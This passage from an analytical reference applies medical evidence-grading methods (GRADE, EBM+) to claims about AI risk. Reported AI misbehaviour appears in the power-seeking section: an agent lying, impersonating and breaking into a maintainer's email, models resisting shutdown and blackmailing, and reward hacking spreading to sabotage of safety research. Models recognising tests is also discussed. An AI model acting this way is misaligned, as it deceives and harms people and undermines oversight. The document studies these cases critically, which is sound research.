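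Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming also relies on striking anecdotes, and that many studies have no control condition. Researchers often fail to say what would distinguish scheming from following instructions, and they describe results with words such as "pretending", which imply that the model has intentions. One study of cheating at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of a hack, though some of these may just have been bad moves.

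Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control for the shutdown experiments. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down has conflicting instructions. Researchers could instead tell it to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result reflects conflicting instructions, and only the shutdown story makes it alarming. According to its own supplementary material, the blackmail experiment used a scenario that ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

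They also respond to several likely objections, including that anecdotes are good enough when the concern is the worst case. They reply that a tennis player who makes one wrong line call may have cheated or made a mistake, and we can tell which only from a pattern. This is a good argument about motive, but it doesn't weaken the existence claim, because the call was wrong either way.

Another objection is that AI improves too fast for careful studies. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes does not hold here, and that releasing rough results early is sometimes right. They object more firmly to the argument that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, because letting the stakes influence the assessment invites groupthink. The drug regulators' approach avoids this problem. They withdrew products based on case reports because waiting was dangerous, and they did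 not have to rate those reports as stronger evidence to do so.

Biyani and colleagues have since answered part of the critique by counting responses instead of relying on anecdotes. They found that a plain request to stop work drew the most disobedience in recorded sessions. This finding is close to the dessert test and favours Summerfield's more ordinary explanation.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

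Cause is hardest to establish in the suicides of people who had confided in chatbots. Many of the reported cases involve teenagers, some of whom had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Lawsuits allege that poor safeguards contributed to their mental health problems. Mengesha and colleagues cite a news report that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle cases of this kind, but a settlement doesn't establish a cause. The United Nations panel writes that chatbots' habit of agreeing with users "has been linked to" severe incidents, including documented deaths. The documents show that the people died, but the causal link needs separate evidence.

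A typical case rates as "possible" on the WHO-UMC scale, because the timing fits but an existing illness or other events in the person's life could also explain the death. If a court or company holds records that investigators haven't yet examined, "conditional" fits better. A death can almost never be rated "certain", because nobody can repeat the exposure, as Puliyel and Naik note of fatal drug reactions.

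Coincidence is a serious possibility with so many users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. But with so many people at risk, even a small harmful effect could cause many deaths. Incident databases also don't record any deaths that chatbots prevent.

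Complete records could raise a case to "probable". The strongest records would show that the person was well before using the chatbot heavily, improved during a break from it and got worse on returning. Evidence that the chatbot introduced a harmful belief, which the person had never expressed before and later repeated to others, would also count. Rerunning the conversation could show whether the model reliably gives such replies, but not what the person would have done without them.

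The grade should fall if the person's plans came before the conversations, if the chatbot had consistently urged them to seek help, or if another event explains the timing better. Investigators also need to find out whether the person used the chatbot more because they were already getting worse.

Better evidence on whether chatbots contribute to suicide in general would need to come from large groups. If a company introduced a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, researchers could compare rates of self-harm between users who had it and users still waiting for it. A lower rate among users with the safeguard would be good evidence that the old responses had been causing harm, or at least failing to prevent it.

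## Theoretical arguments and evidence about mechanisms

A comparison of that kind could show that a safeguard lowers the rate of self-harm without showing how. It would be statistical evidence, which shows how often something happens or that one thing varies with another. Mechanistic evidence concerns how a cause would produce its effect, such as transcripts in which a chatbot talks somebody out of seeking help. Nobody can collect statistics on systems that don't exist yet, so a grade for the power-seeking claim depends heavily on how much weight we give a good account of the process.

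### The dispute in medicine

Rankings of medical evidence put randomised trials at the top and reasoning from mechanisms near the bottom. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) notes that GRADE's ranking omits such reasoning altogether. *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007) had argued for giving it a much larger role. Williamson's *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* states their thesis that establishing a causal claim normally requires both a suitable correlation between cause and effect and a mechanism that can account for it. For example, birth rates may be higher where there are more storks, but there is no mechanism by which storks could bring babies.

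Russo and Williamson support their view with the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the 1840s that disinfecting doctors' hands prevented childbed fever. His colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Howick uses the same case against Russo and Williamson, since mothers and babies died while doctors waited for a mechanism. Doctors also used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

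Williamson replies to Howick that the thesis only requires evidence that some mechanism exists, and that a good trial can provide that evidence. Howick objects that the requirement is then circular, because any trial that finds an effect would meet it. On Williamson's reading, the two sides largely agree about what to do with a strong trial. The dispute matters more when trials are weak or missing, as they usually are in AI.

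Howick worries about mechanistic reasoning because the body is so complex that researchers easily miss a relevant mechanism, and because even a known mechanism can respond to treatment in unexpected ways. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. He would still accept mechanistic reasoning if researchers have identified the whole chain from treatment to outcome, know how each part behaves under treatment, and have allowed for chance and complexity. His example is a large goitre that presses on the windpipe. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a smaller obstruction makes breathing easier, so he doubts that anyone needed the trial that confirmed the benefit.

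EBM+, a group of philosophers and health researchers, offers a procedure for telling good mechanistic evidence from a plausible story. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, 2018) tells the assessor to write down a specific mechanism and look for evidence on each part of it. The assessor then asks whether the research methods are well understood, whether independent methods agree, whether the mechanism works in different settings, and whether some other process might cancel its effect.

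The mechanism and the correlation each get one of seven statuses: established, provisionally established, arguable, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out or ruled out. The causal claim takes the lower of the two. For example, if the correlation is established but the mechanism is only arguable, the causal claim is arguable. A strong trial can raise the status of the mechanism too, so the rule doesn't automatically penalise treatments that nobody can explain.

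Parkkinen and colleagues compare the two kinds of evidence to the steel and concrete in reinforced concrete, because each is strong where the other is weak. A trial measures the net effect, including the effects of unknown counteracting processes. Knowledge of the mechanism helps to rule out confounding, which is the help the jobs claim needs. If records from individual firms showed managers buying an AI tool, giving it the work of junior staff and then cancelling junior vacancies, that would strengthen the causal claim more than another few million payroll records with the same confounding.

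### Irregular heartbeats and greenhouse gases

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and doctors knew that irregular rhythms often preceded sudden death. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors widely prescribed them, believing they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief in the late 1980s. Its main comparison included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, according to Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even in patients whose extra beats they could suppress.

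Howick counts CAST among the cases where a tightly controlled trial overturned mechanistic reasoning. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that nobody had graded the mechanistic evidence properly, and that there was little reason to assume that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how that assumption came to be accepted. In Holman's account, the cardiologist Bernard Lown had warned that only a minority of patients needed the treatment. Drug companies supported another cardiologist, who led the conference on what evidence regulators should require and prevented critical discussion of the assumption.

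Anyone grading the evidence explicitly would probably have marked the link between extra heartbeats and deaths as untested. That would have been a good reason to doubt the drugs' benefit, but it took a trial to show that they were killing people. The biology claim has a similar gap, because Zhang's computer-based tasks stand in for laboratory success much as fewer extra beats stood in for survival. Hong and colleagues needed a real laboratory to test the link.

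Trials have the opposite weakness, in that their results may not apply to other people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors extended the CAST result, which came from patients in the two years after a heart attack, to people with quite different heart conditions without direct data. Knowing how a drug works helps doctors judge whether a result applies to other patients. Parkkinen and colleagues give the example of ACE inhibitors, which work less well for many African Caribbean patients because the hormone system through which the drugs lower blood pressure is less active in them.

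Scientists understood the mechanism of the greenhouse effect long before they had statistical evidence that humans were changing the climate. In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat radiation. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. The IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on the climate in 1995. Its best estimate for a doubling is now about 3°C, so Arrhenius was right about the direction of the effect but overestimated its size by nearly a factor of two.

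The theory also made a prediction that rival explanations did not. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere while cooling the stratosphere above it. A brighter sun would have warmed both. Later measurements found that the lower atmosphere had warmed and the stratosphere had cooled.

On a strict reading of the Russo–Williamson thesis, human-caused warming was not established until it appeared in the temperature record. That seems like the right grade for the evidence, but it would have been a poor reason to ignore the theory in 1980. Laboratory measurements supported the main steps in the theory by then, and waiting for the temperature record to confirm it meant adding more carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

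### The argument for power-seeking

The power-seeking claim is that far abler systems, trained by today's methods, would gain or keep power that their developers have not allowed. One version of the argument for it has five premises:

1. The systems will pursue goals, choosing actions for their expected results.
2. Training will leave some of them with goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Extra resources, access or influence will help with most of those goals.
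4. Some systems will act accordingly, despite any restraint that training has given them.
5. Developers will fail to stop some of these attempts.

Direct observation supports the first premise, since agents already plan and carry out long programming tasks. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, object that language models are "plot extenders", which continue whatever the context has started and cannot question whether it still makes sense. This is a fair objection to the claim that a model has goals of its own, but it weakens the premise less, because a system that extends a plot about collecting passwords still collects them.

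The evidence for the second premise is partly an account of how training works and partly experimental. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed it at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that they warned that this training rewards a high score, which is different from teaching a system to help people. Claude Opus 4.6's use of an answer key is the kind of behaviour one would expect if they are right.

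A 2025 experiment at Anthropic tested whether such cheating leads to other misbehaviour. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also tried to sabotage safety research in about 12% of test runs, without being trained to do so. The best objection to the premise is that rewarding high scores doesn't necessarily produce a system whose goal is high scores. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, which may be honest work or a narrow habit of cheating on one kind of test. Anthropic's experiment gives this objection some support, because telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. This result also suggests that developers may be able to stop cheating from leading to sabotage.

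The third premise is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. Its support is mostly theoretical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in 2021, and a simple example shows the idea. An agent has to choose between two doors. Behind the first it is switched off, which is one possible outcome. Behind the second it can go on to any of n other outcomes. If its goal ranks all n + 1 outcomes at random, the chance that its favourite lies behind the second door is

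n / (n + 1)

or 75% for three outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine. The theorems extend this to a broad class of environments with the right symmetries, where the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open.

The phrase "most goals" is the weak point, because training does not pick goals at random and developers try hard to make obedience to them one of the goals. The theorems also describe agents that choose perfectly, which trained models do not do. Turner himself later objected to citing the theorems as evidence about trained systems. The theorems show that the premise is coherent and doesn't depend on giving machines human ambitions, but they don't establish how likely a particular training method is to produce a system that seeks power.

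Recent incidents support the fourth premise. According to Christiano, a Claude agent in a 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied about what it had done, created a second persona to argue for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. Archer and Suhendra also mention that OpenAI's models breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Laboratory tests of shutdown also support the premise, though clearer instructions removed much of the resistance in the earlier tests.

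Archer and Suhendra think that such cases show the limits of today's models and are not early signs of rogue AI. They argue that a truly general intelligence would reconsider a command that led to absurd results, so an all-powerful system that follows instructions mindlessly is a contradiction. They may be right that abler systems will misunderstand people less often, in which case some of today's incidents make the future risk look larger than it is. But a system could understand what people want and still not do it, just as a fraudster can understand what his victims want and still cheat them. The lies in Christiano's example are hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the maintainer would accept.

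The fifth premise is supported partly by evidence that models can recognise tests. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also stressed this point. Hinton compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Parkkinen and colleagues allow analogies to confirm a mechanism only to a low degree, and this one leaves out developers' ability to use other AI systems as monitors, restrict what an agent can reach, and watch for theft from outside. However, the claim covers small gains as well as large ones. If agents make 1,000 attempts and the defences stop 99% of them, ten still succeed. The premise is therefore fairly strong for stolen passwords and much weaker for control of a company or a country.

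### How a chain of premises weakens

Suppose an assessor gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.8. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the argument probably fails even though each premise is likely to be true. Small differences in the probability given to each premise also produce large differences in the result. A probability of 0.7 for each premise gives about 0.17, while 0.9 gives about 0.59.

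The premises of this argument are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 70% chance that today's training methods produce single-minded planners, in which case each premise has a probability of 0.95. Otherwise each has a probability of 0.45. The overall probability of each premise is still 0.8, but the probability that all five hold is now

0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.55

The probability that all the premises are true would be 0.8 if they were always either all true or all false, and zero if exactly one of them always failed. An assessor can avoid assuming independence by estimating the probability of each premise given that all the earlier ones are true, then multiplying those probabilities.

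The number of premises can also distort the estimate. If someone splits a premise with probability 0.8 into two and gives each half 0.8, the argument's overall probability falls from 0.33 to 0.26, though they have learned nothing new about AI. If the original 0.8 was right, each half should get about 0.89, so that the two still multiply to 0.8.

The 0.33 covers only one route to the conclusion. A model might also imitate the power-hungry characters in its training text, or a criminal might order an agent to take over other people's computers against the developer's wishes. If such routes have a 20% chance of making the claim true when the main argument fails, the claim's total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.46. None of these inputs is a measurement, so the arithmetic is most useful for finding which premise a disagreement depends on.

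The EBM+ rule of taking the lowest status among a claim's parts suits a claim with two parts, a correlation and a mechanism. It would overrate the conclusion of a long chain of premises, because it would rate the conclusion as arguable whether it rested on five arguable premises or fifty.

### Criteria for grading an argument

The cases suggest five criteria for grading a theoretical argument. The table applies them to the reasoning behind the heart drugs before the CAST trial, the greenhouse theory as it developed, and the argument for power-seeking as it stood at the end of 2026.

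| Criterion | Heart drugs | Greenhouse effect | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit premises | The step from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths was largely an assumption | Physical laws and measured quantities | Stated in some versions, though "goal" and "power" remain vague |
| Tested links | First link only | Heat absorption measured from 1859 | Several links tested, on today's models and often in staged settings |
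| Predictions made in advance | Fewer deaths; the trial found more | Warming below, cooling above; both found | Resistance to shutdown, predicted in 2008; found in tests, but confusion and persistence with a task also predict it |
| Known counteracting processes | Doctors overlooked the drugs' own harm to heart rhythm | Clouds and air pollution, with estimates of their size | Training in obedience and outside monitoring, of unknown strength in future systems |
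| Survival of criticism | Organisers headed off the critics | Answered the main objections over decades | Narrower than in 2008, with live objections to most premises |

Surviving criticism is more useful evidence for an argument when its supporters answer objections by making it more precise than when they make its terms vaguer. The greenhouse theory became more precise in response to an early objection. In 1900 Knut Ångström's measurements suggested that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make little difference. Physicists later showed that extra carbon dioxide still has an effect in the thin upper layers of the atmosphere, which matter most because heat escapes to space from there.

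Even well-tested links may not hold for later systems. Parkkinen and colleagues describe several ways to extend a finding from one population to another, and two of them suit AI. The first is to find the same effect in many different populations, so a behaviour that appears in models from several companies and persists through several generations is more likely to appear in the next. The second is to infer shared mechanisms from common ancestry, as biologists do with related species. Successive models share training methods and often data, which supports a similar inference, but it weakens as the relationship becomes more distant.

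Howick and Aronson warn that mechanisms found under tightly controlled laboratory conditions may not apply elsewhere. They also cite what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers can't be sure a mechanism works the same way in a new population without already knowing what they hoped to infer about it. Nobody can examine an AI system from 2035 to see whether its goals formed as they do in today's models. The power-seeking claim is therefore speculative on the EBM+ scale, though that doesn't mean it is unlikely.

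### What expert endorsement adds

Christiano told his Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped the risk was lower because governments might slow development. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. By a takeover he means that AI systems make the decisions on Earth and people can't stop them. A system could satisfy the power-seeking claim by keeping one password, so his takeover forecast needs many more premises than the five above.

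An expert's opinion is extra evidence if the expert knows something that isn't public or can check the reasoning better than the assessor can. Both may be true of Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and was head of AI safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute. He also has conflicting incentives, since he runs a non-profit that works on alignment and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Much of his public case rests on incidents and arguments that an assessor can examine directly. An assessor who has already counted those should give his endorsement only a little extra weight, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Hinton's agreement deserves some weight because he spent his career assuming that smarter machines would be a good thing, but he and Christiano share arguments, so they are not independent sources.

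Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a contrasting view in the same week, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace limited mostly by how fast people and organisations can change. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced for them. They treat alignment as one defence among many and want far more effort put into making society resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as something like a separate species in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

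These experts disagree about the next few years, but much of their disagreement is not about the power-seeking claim. Kapoor and colleagues' points bear mainly on how soon much more capable systems will do open-ended work, and on how much a misbehaving system could achieve against slow institutions and other defences. Someone could accept all these points and still expect such a system to take access that its developers had refused to give it. An assessor using expert opinion on the claim should ask each expert which of the five premises they doubt, and what result would change their mind.

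## Grading a body of evidence with GRADE

After checking each study, incident and argument separately, an assessor still has to grade the body of evidence as a whole. The usual method in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to *Developing WHO guidelines*, its developers wanted one system to replace the confusing array then in use. More than 90 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization (WHO).

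The guidance on GRADE then became confusing too, as papers accumulated over 20 years. In *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, describes it as out of date and poorly organised. He and his colleagues therefore published a simpler version, Core GRADE, in the medical journal The BMJ.

### The question and the threshold

GRADE users state their question in the PICO format (population, intervention, comparison and outcome). They grade each outcome separately because the same trials may provide good evidence about deaths but poor evidence about quality of life.

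The panel also chooses a threshold for its certainty rating. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two options: no effect, or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. The grade then expresses how certain the panel is that the true effect lies on a particular side of that threshold.

The threshold a panel chooses can change the grade. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. A panel asking whether the drugs save any lives has no reason to mark this evidence down for imprecision, because the whole interval is above zero. A panel that counts only ten or more lives per 1,000 as important does have a reason, because the true figure could be six. If that panel lowers its threshold to five, it no longer has a reason to mark the evidence down, because the whole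 interval is above five.

### The starting level

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies starts at low because the people who got a treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways the analysis can't adjust for.

ROBINS-I, the tool for assessing bias in studies without randomisation, already covers confounding, so assessors who use it can start observational evidence at high certainty and then mark it down for confounding, as the dental review *Does immediate dentin sealing influence postoperative sensitivity* explains. *GRADE guidelines* (2019) argues that this makes randomised and observational studies easier to compare. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) still start observational evidence at low certainty, and think both approaches should lead to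 the same final grade.

Studies with no comparison group almost always provide very low-certainty evidence. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. One study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found that 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalized with bleeding within 30 days, and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Hardly anyone suffers these injuries in a given month without the procedure, so the study provides high-certainty evidence without a control group.

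### Five reasons to rate down

**Risk of bias.** Assessors classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias and check how much weight each group carries in the combined result. They usually lower the rating by one level if the high-risk studies carry more than about 55% or 65% of the weight. Otherwise they compare the two groups' results. For example, patients given corticosteroids for pneumonia left hospital 1 day sooner in low-risk trials and 4.4 days sooner in high-risk trials, so the reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. If the results had agreed, the reviewers could have used every trial without lowering the rating, because the suspected bias would apparently have had little effect.

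The direction of a bias matters too. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew which patients were taking it, which would have made them more likely to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the lack of blinding made this result more convincing.

Assessors rate evidence down for **inconsistency** when studies of the same question have conflicting results that nobody can explain. Reviewers should list possible explanations, such as the dose or the patients' age, before testing them against the results.

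**Indirectness.** Assessors compare the studies with the question and judge how likely the effect is to differ. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) say in *Core GRADE 5* that differences between patients seldom justify rating down, because a treatment's relative effect is usually similar across groups. A substitute outcome is a more serious problem and can justify rating down two levels. For example, a drug's effect on calcium in the body is very indirect evidence of whether it prevents fractures.

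Good trials can also become indirect evidence when circumstances change. Antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19 in trials run in 2020 and 2021, but laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised the later omicron variants much less well. With no trials against omicron, a WHO panel judged the earlier trials very indirect and strongly recommended against the drugs.

Assessors lower the rating for **imprecision** by one level if the confidence interval crosses the threshold, and usually by two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In close cases, they can take off one level if "likely helps" describes the result better, or two if "may help" does.

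An interval that does not cross the threshold can still be a problem if the effect is implausibly large and the trials are small, because early results of this kind often fail to replicate. Assessors then check whether the trials together have as many participants as a single trial would need to detect a modest effect. For instance, detecting a fall from 10% to 7.5% takes about 2,000 people per arm.

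**Publication bias.** Researchers used the American drug regulator's records to trace 74 antidepressant trials. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. A reader of the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, whereas the regulator counted 38 out of 74. Where no such records exist, Guyatt and colleagues suggest rating the evidence down if the studies are all small and companies ran most or all of them.

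### Rating up and stating the result

Reviewers can rate observational evidence above its starting level if the studies are sound. They can raise it one level if the risk more than doubles or halves, and two levels if it changes fivefold, because confounding is unlikely to produce effects that large. Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies raising the evidence one level.

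A dose-response gradient, in which more of the cause goes with more of the effect, can also raise the grade. Guyatt and colleagues warn that it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but smoking was the cause, and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

*Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* describes a third reason, which is part of the full GRADE system but not Core GRADE. It applies when confounding probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still do better than the others, the drug's true effect is probably larger than the measured one.

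The final grade determines how a panel words its conclusion. At high certainty, the panel can write that a treatment has a benefit, at moderate certainty that it likely has one, and at low certainty that it may have one. At very low certainty, the panel writes that the evidence is very uncertain.

Assessors settle a grade by judgment as well as by adding and subtracting levels. In Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, a reviewer asks about a single small trial whose grade seemed too high. The reply says that the evidence is clearly low and possibly very low, and that taking three levels off for imprecision could be reasonable. It adds that a grade should match the assessors' considered judgment. This gives assessors a lot of freedom, but they have to record a reason for every step, so a reader who disagrees can see where.

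### Grading the biology claim

The following grade is this reference's own illustration, and no GRADE panel has reviewed it. The claim is that a larger share of novices can complete the hands-on steps of producing a virus with help from the leading models of late 2026 than similar people can with only the internet. The threshold is no effect, because any increase in that share would make the claim true.

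The evidence starts at **high**, because the main study is the randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

*Risk of bias* does not change the rating. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the laboratory outcomes took little judgment to score, and the few people in the internet arm who used AI anyway did not affect the conclusions.

*Inconsistency* does not change the rating. There is only one full-scale laboratory trial. Zhang found a fourfold improvement on computer tasks, but those tasks measured a different outcome, which readily explains the gap between the two studies.

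*Indirectness* lowers the rating by one level, though this is disputed. The trial matches the claim on the participants, the equipped laboratory and the absence of safeguards, but it tested models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several serious mistakes that the older ones made, so the effect has probably changed.

The laboratory trial did not establish a benefit, which weakens the argument that the change favours the biology claim because newer models should help more. Guyatt and colleagues accept a similar but stronger argument about a comparison of two cancer drugs, sunitinib and interferon. Patients who got worse on interferon could switch to sunitinib, which should have narrowed the gap between the groups. Sunitinib still came out ahead, so the switching was no reason to doubt that it was better.

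Imprecision lowers the rating by one level, though this judgement is also disputed. If "complete the hands-on steps" means finishing the whole core sequence, the interval runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better, which justifies taking off two levels. If it means succeeding at a typical task, the researchers' pooled estimate favours AI, with an 86% probability of some benefit. Its interval also includes no effect, but "likely helps" fairly describes an 86% probability, so one level seems enough. A stricter assessor could take off two, because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

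*Publication bias* does not change the grade, because the researchers published a result that showed no clear benefit. Missing company studies would matter more if the grade depended on written trials.

Core GRADE allows rating up only for studies without randomisation, so the trial's evidence can't be rated up. The trial shows little sign of a dose-response gradient anyway, since people who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive.

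| | Old models: no level off | Old models: one level off |
|---|---|---|
| **Success at a typical task** (one level off for imprecision) | Moderate | **Low** |
| **Success at the whole sequence** (two levels off) | Low | Very low |

Low is the most defensible grade, so the claim should read "leading models of late 2026 may help novices". Under Core GRADE, assessors who prefer the bottom row would normally grade the certainty that AI makes little or no difference, because slightly fewer people finished the whole sequence with AI than without it.

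When direct evidence is this weak, Guyatt and colleagues recommend looking for indirect evidence that might be graded higher. Zhang's study is the obvious candidate, but its outcome, answering questions on a computer, is a substitute, so its grade could drop by two levels. It might drop a third level because the study found such a large effect with only 57 participants, so it can't raise the overall grade.

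The laboratory trial is better evidence for a more reassuring claim, that the models of mid-2025 did not make these novices more than 2.8 times as likely to succeed. That threshold is borrowed from Anthropic's written trial of Claude Opus 4, in which the company treated an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable. In the laboratory trial, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish the whole sequence as people without it, and the interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, lies entirely below the threshold. This is good evidence for the claim, although only nine people succeeded and a cautious assessor might lower the rating by one level.

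The same reassurance deserves a lower grade for the models of late 2026. Newer models probably help more, so the true uplift could now be above the threshold. When a company replaces a model with a more capable one, evidence that the old model was safe loses more value than evidence that it was dangerous.

### From certainty to a recommendation

GRADE panels judge how strongly to recommend an action separately from grading the evidence, so a low grade doesn't settle what a government or company should do. According to *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013), the strength of a recommendation depends on the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, how people value the outcomes, and the cost.

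Andrews and colleagues use hormone replacement therapy to show what happens when panels confuse the two judgments. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it protected women from heart disease after the menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Doctors took the panels' recommendations as strong, and many urged their patients to take the hormones. Randomised trials later refuted the heart benefit, at least for women well past the menopause, while the cancer risk turned out to be real. Andrews and colleagues think a weak recommendation would have been right, because women who were more averse to risk could reasonably have refused.

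*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises panels to make strong recommendations normally only when certainty is high or moderate. Andrews and colleagues list five situations in which weak evidence can be enough for a strong recommendation. The last column of the table adds invented parallels from AI.

| Evidence | Strong recommendation | Medical example | Possible AI parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit when life is at risk | Act | Vitamin K for a patient on warfarin with bleeding in the brain | Stop an agent that seems to be attacking a hospital's computers |
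| Weak evidence of benefit, strong evidence of harm or high cost | Don't act | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Don't block every biology question |
| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, strong evidence that one does less harm | Choose the less harmful one | Treating a stomach infection before trying radiotherapy or surgery for an early lymphoma | Choose the filter that blocks fewer legitimate users |
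| Strong evidence that two options work equally well, weak evidence that one is harmful | Avoid the suspect one | Avoiding certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Avoid the model that showed signs of sabotage |
| Strong evidence of a modest benefit, weak evidence of possible catastrophe | Don't act | Withholding testosterone from men with prostate cancer | Don't release a model without safeguards if it may help people make weapons |

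In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 fits the last row, and the company could make it without rating the evidence of danger as strong.

The second and fifth rows can support opposite policies. An opponent of strict biology safeguards can point to their uncertain benefit and the known burden on researchers, while a supporter can point to the modest benefit of unrestricted access and the possible catastrophe. Comparing how much people would regret each mistake helps to settle the dispute. Because a company can remove an unnecessary filter but nobody can undo an epidemic, the comparison favours safeguards that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. The argument is much weaker for a measure that would delay vaccine research for years.

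### How well GRADE fits AI

**Starting level.** Most AI evaluations fit neither of GRADE's starting levels, one for randomised trials and one for observational studies. These evaluations have no comparison group, so they are not randomised trials of the model's effect, but testers control the conditions far more closely than in an ordinary observational study.

The colonoscopy exception covers some AI tests. A company without an AI agent can't have an agent that ignores an order to stop, so testers don't need a control group to show that agents do this. Evidence for the shutdown claim can therefore start with a high rating. The exception doesn't cover tests of dangerous knowledge, because a model that gives correct advice may add nothing to what a search engine provides.

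GRADE's usual rules for observational evidence apply to the jobs claim, so it starts at low certainty. The estimated ratio of 0.81 is too close to 1 to justify rating the claim up, and an assessor could rate it down one level because the gap shrinks after controlling for education. The claim therefore ends at low or very low certainty, whereas the British intelligence criteria allowed up to moderate confidence.

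**Risk of bias.** This domain applies well to AI evaluations if the assessor uses a checklist written for them. The rule about the direction of bias is especially useful because models that recognise a test usually behave better in it, so test recognition is a poor reason to doubt a finding that they misbehaved.

**Inconsistency and indirectness.** GRADE is lenient about differences between patients because researchers have long experience of relative effects carrying over from one group to another. Nobody has shown that they carry over between AI models. In METR's trials, the estimated effect of AI on experienced developers' speed changed direction within about a year. An assessor should therefore expect effects to differ between models unless there is evidence that they don't.

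Guideline panels have faced a milder version of this problem with glucose monitors for diabetes, which also change quickly. According to Guyatt and colleagues, the panels either excluded studies of obsolete devices or included them and lowered the certainty rating. Excluding studies of old AI models would leave almost no laboratory evidence, since new models come out faster than researchers can finish a laboratory trial. If the studies are included, claims about current models will rarely be rated above moderate certainty.

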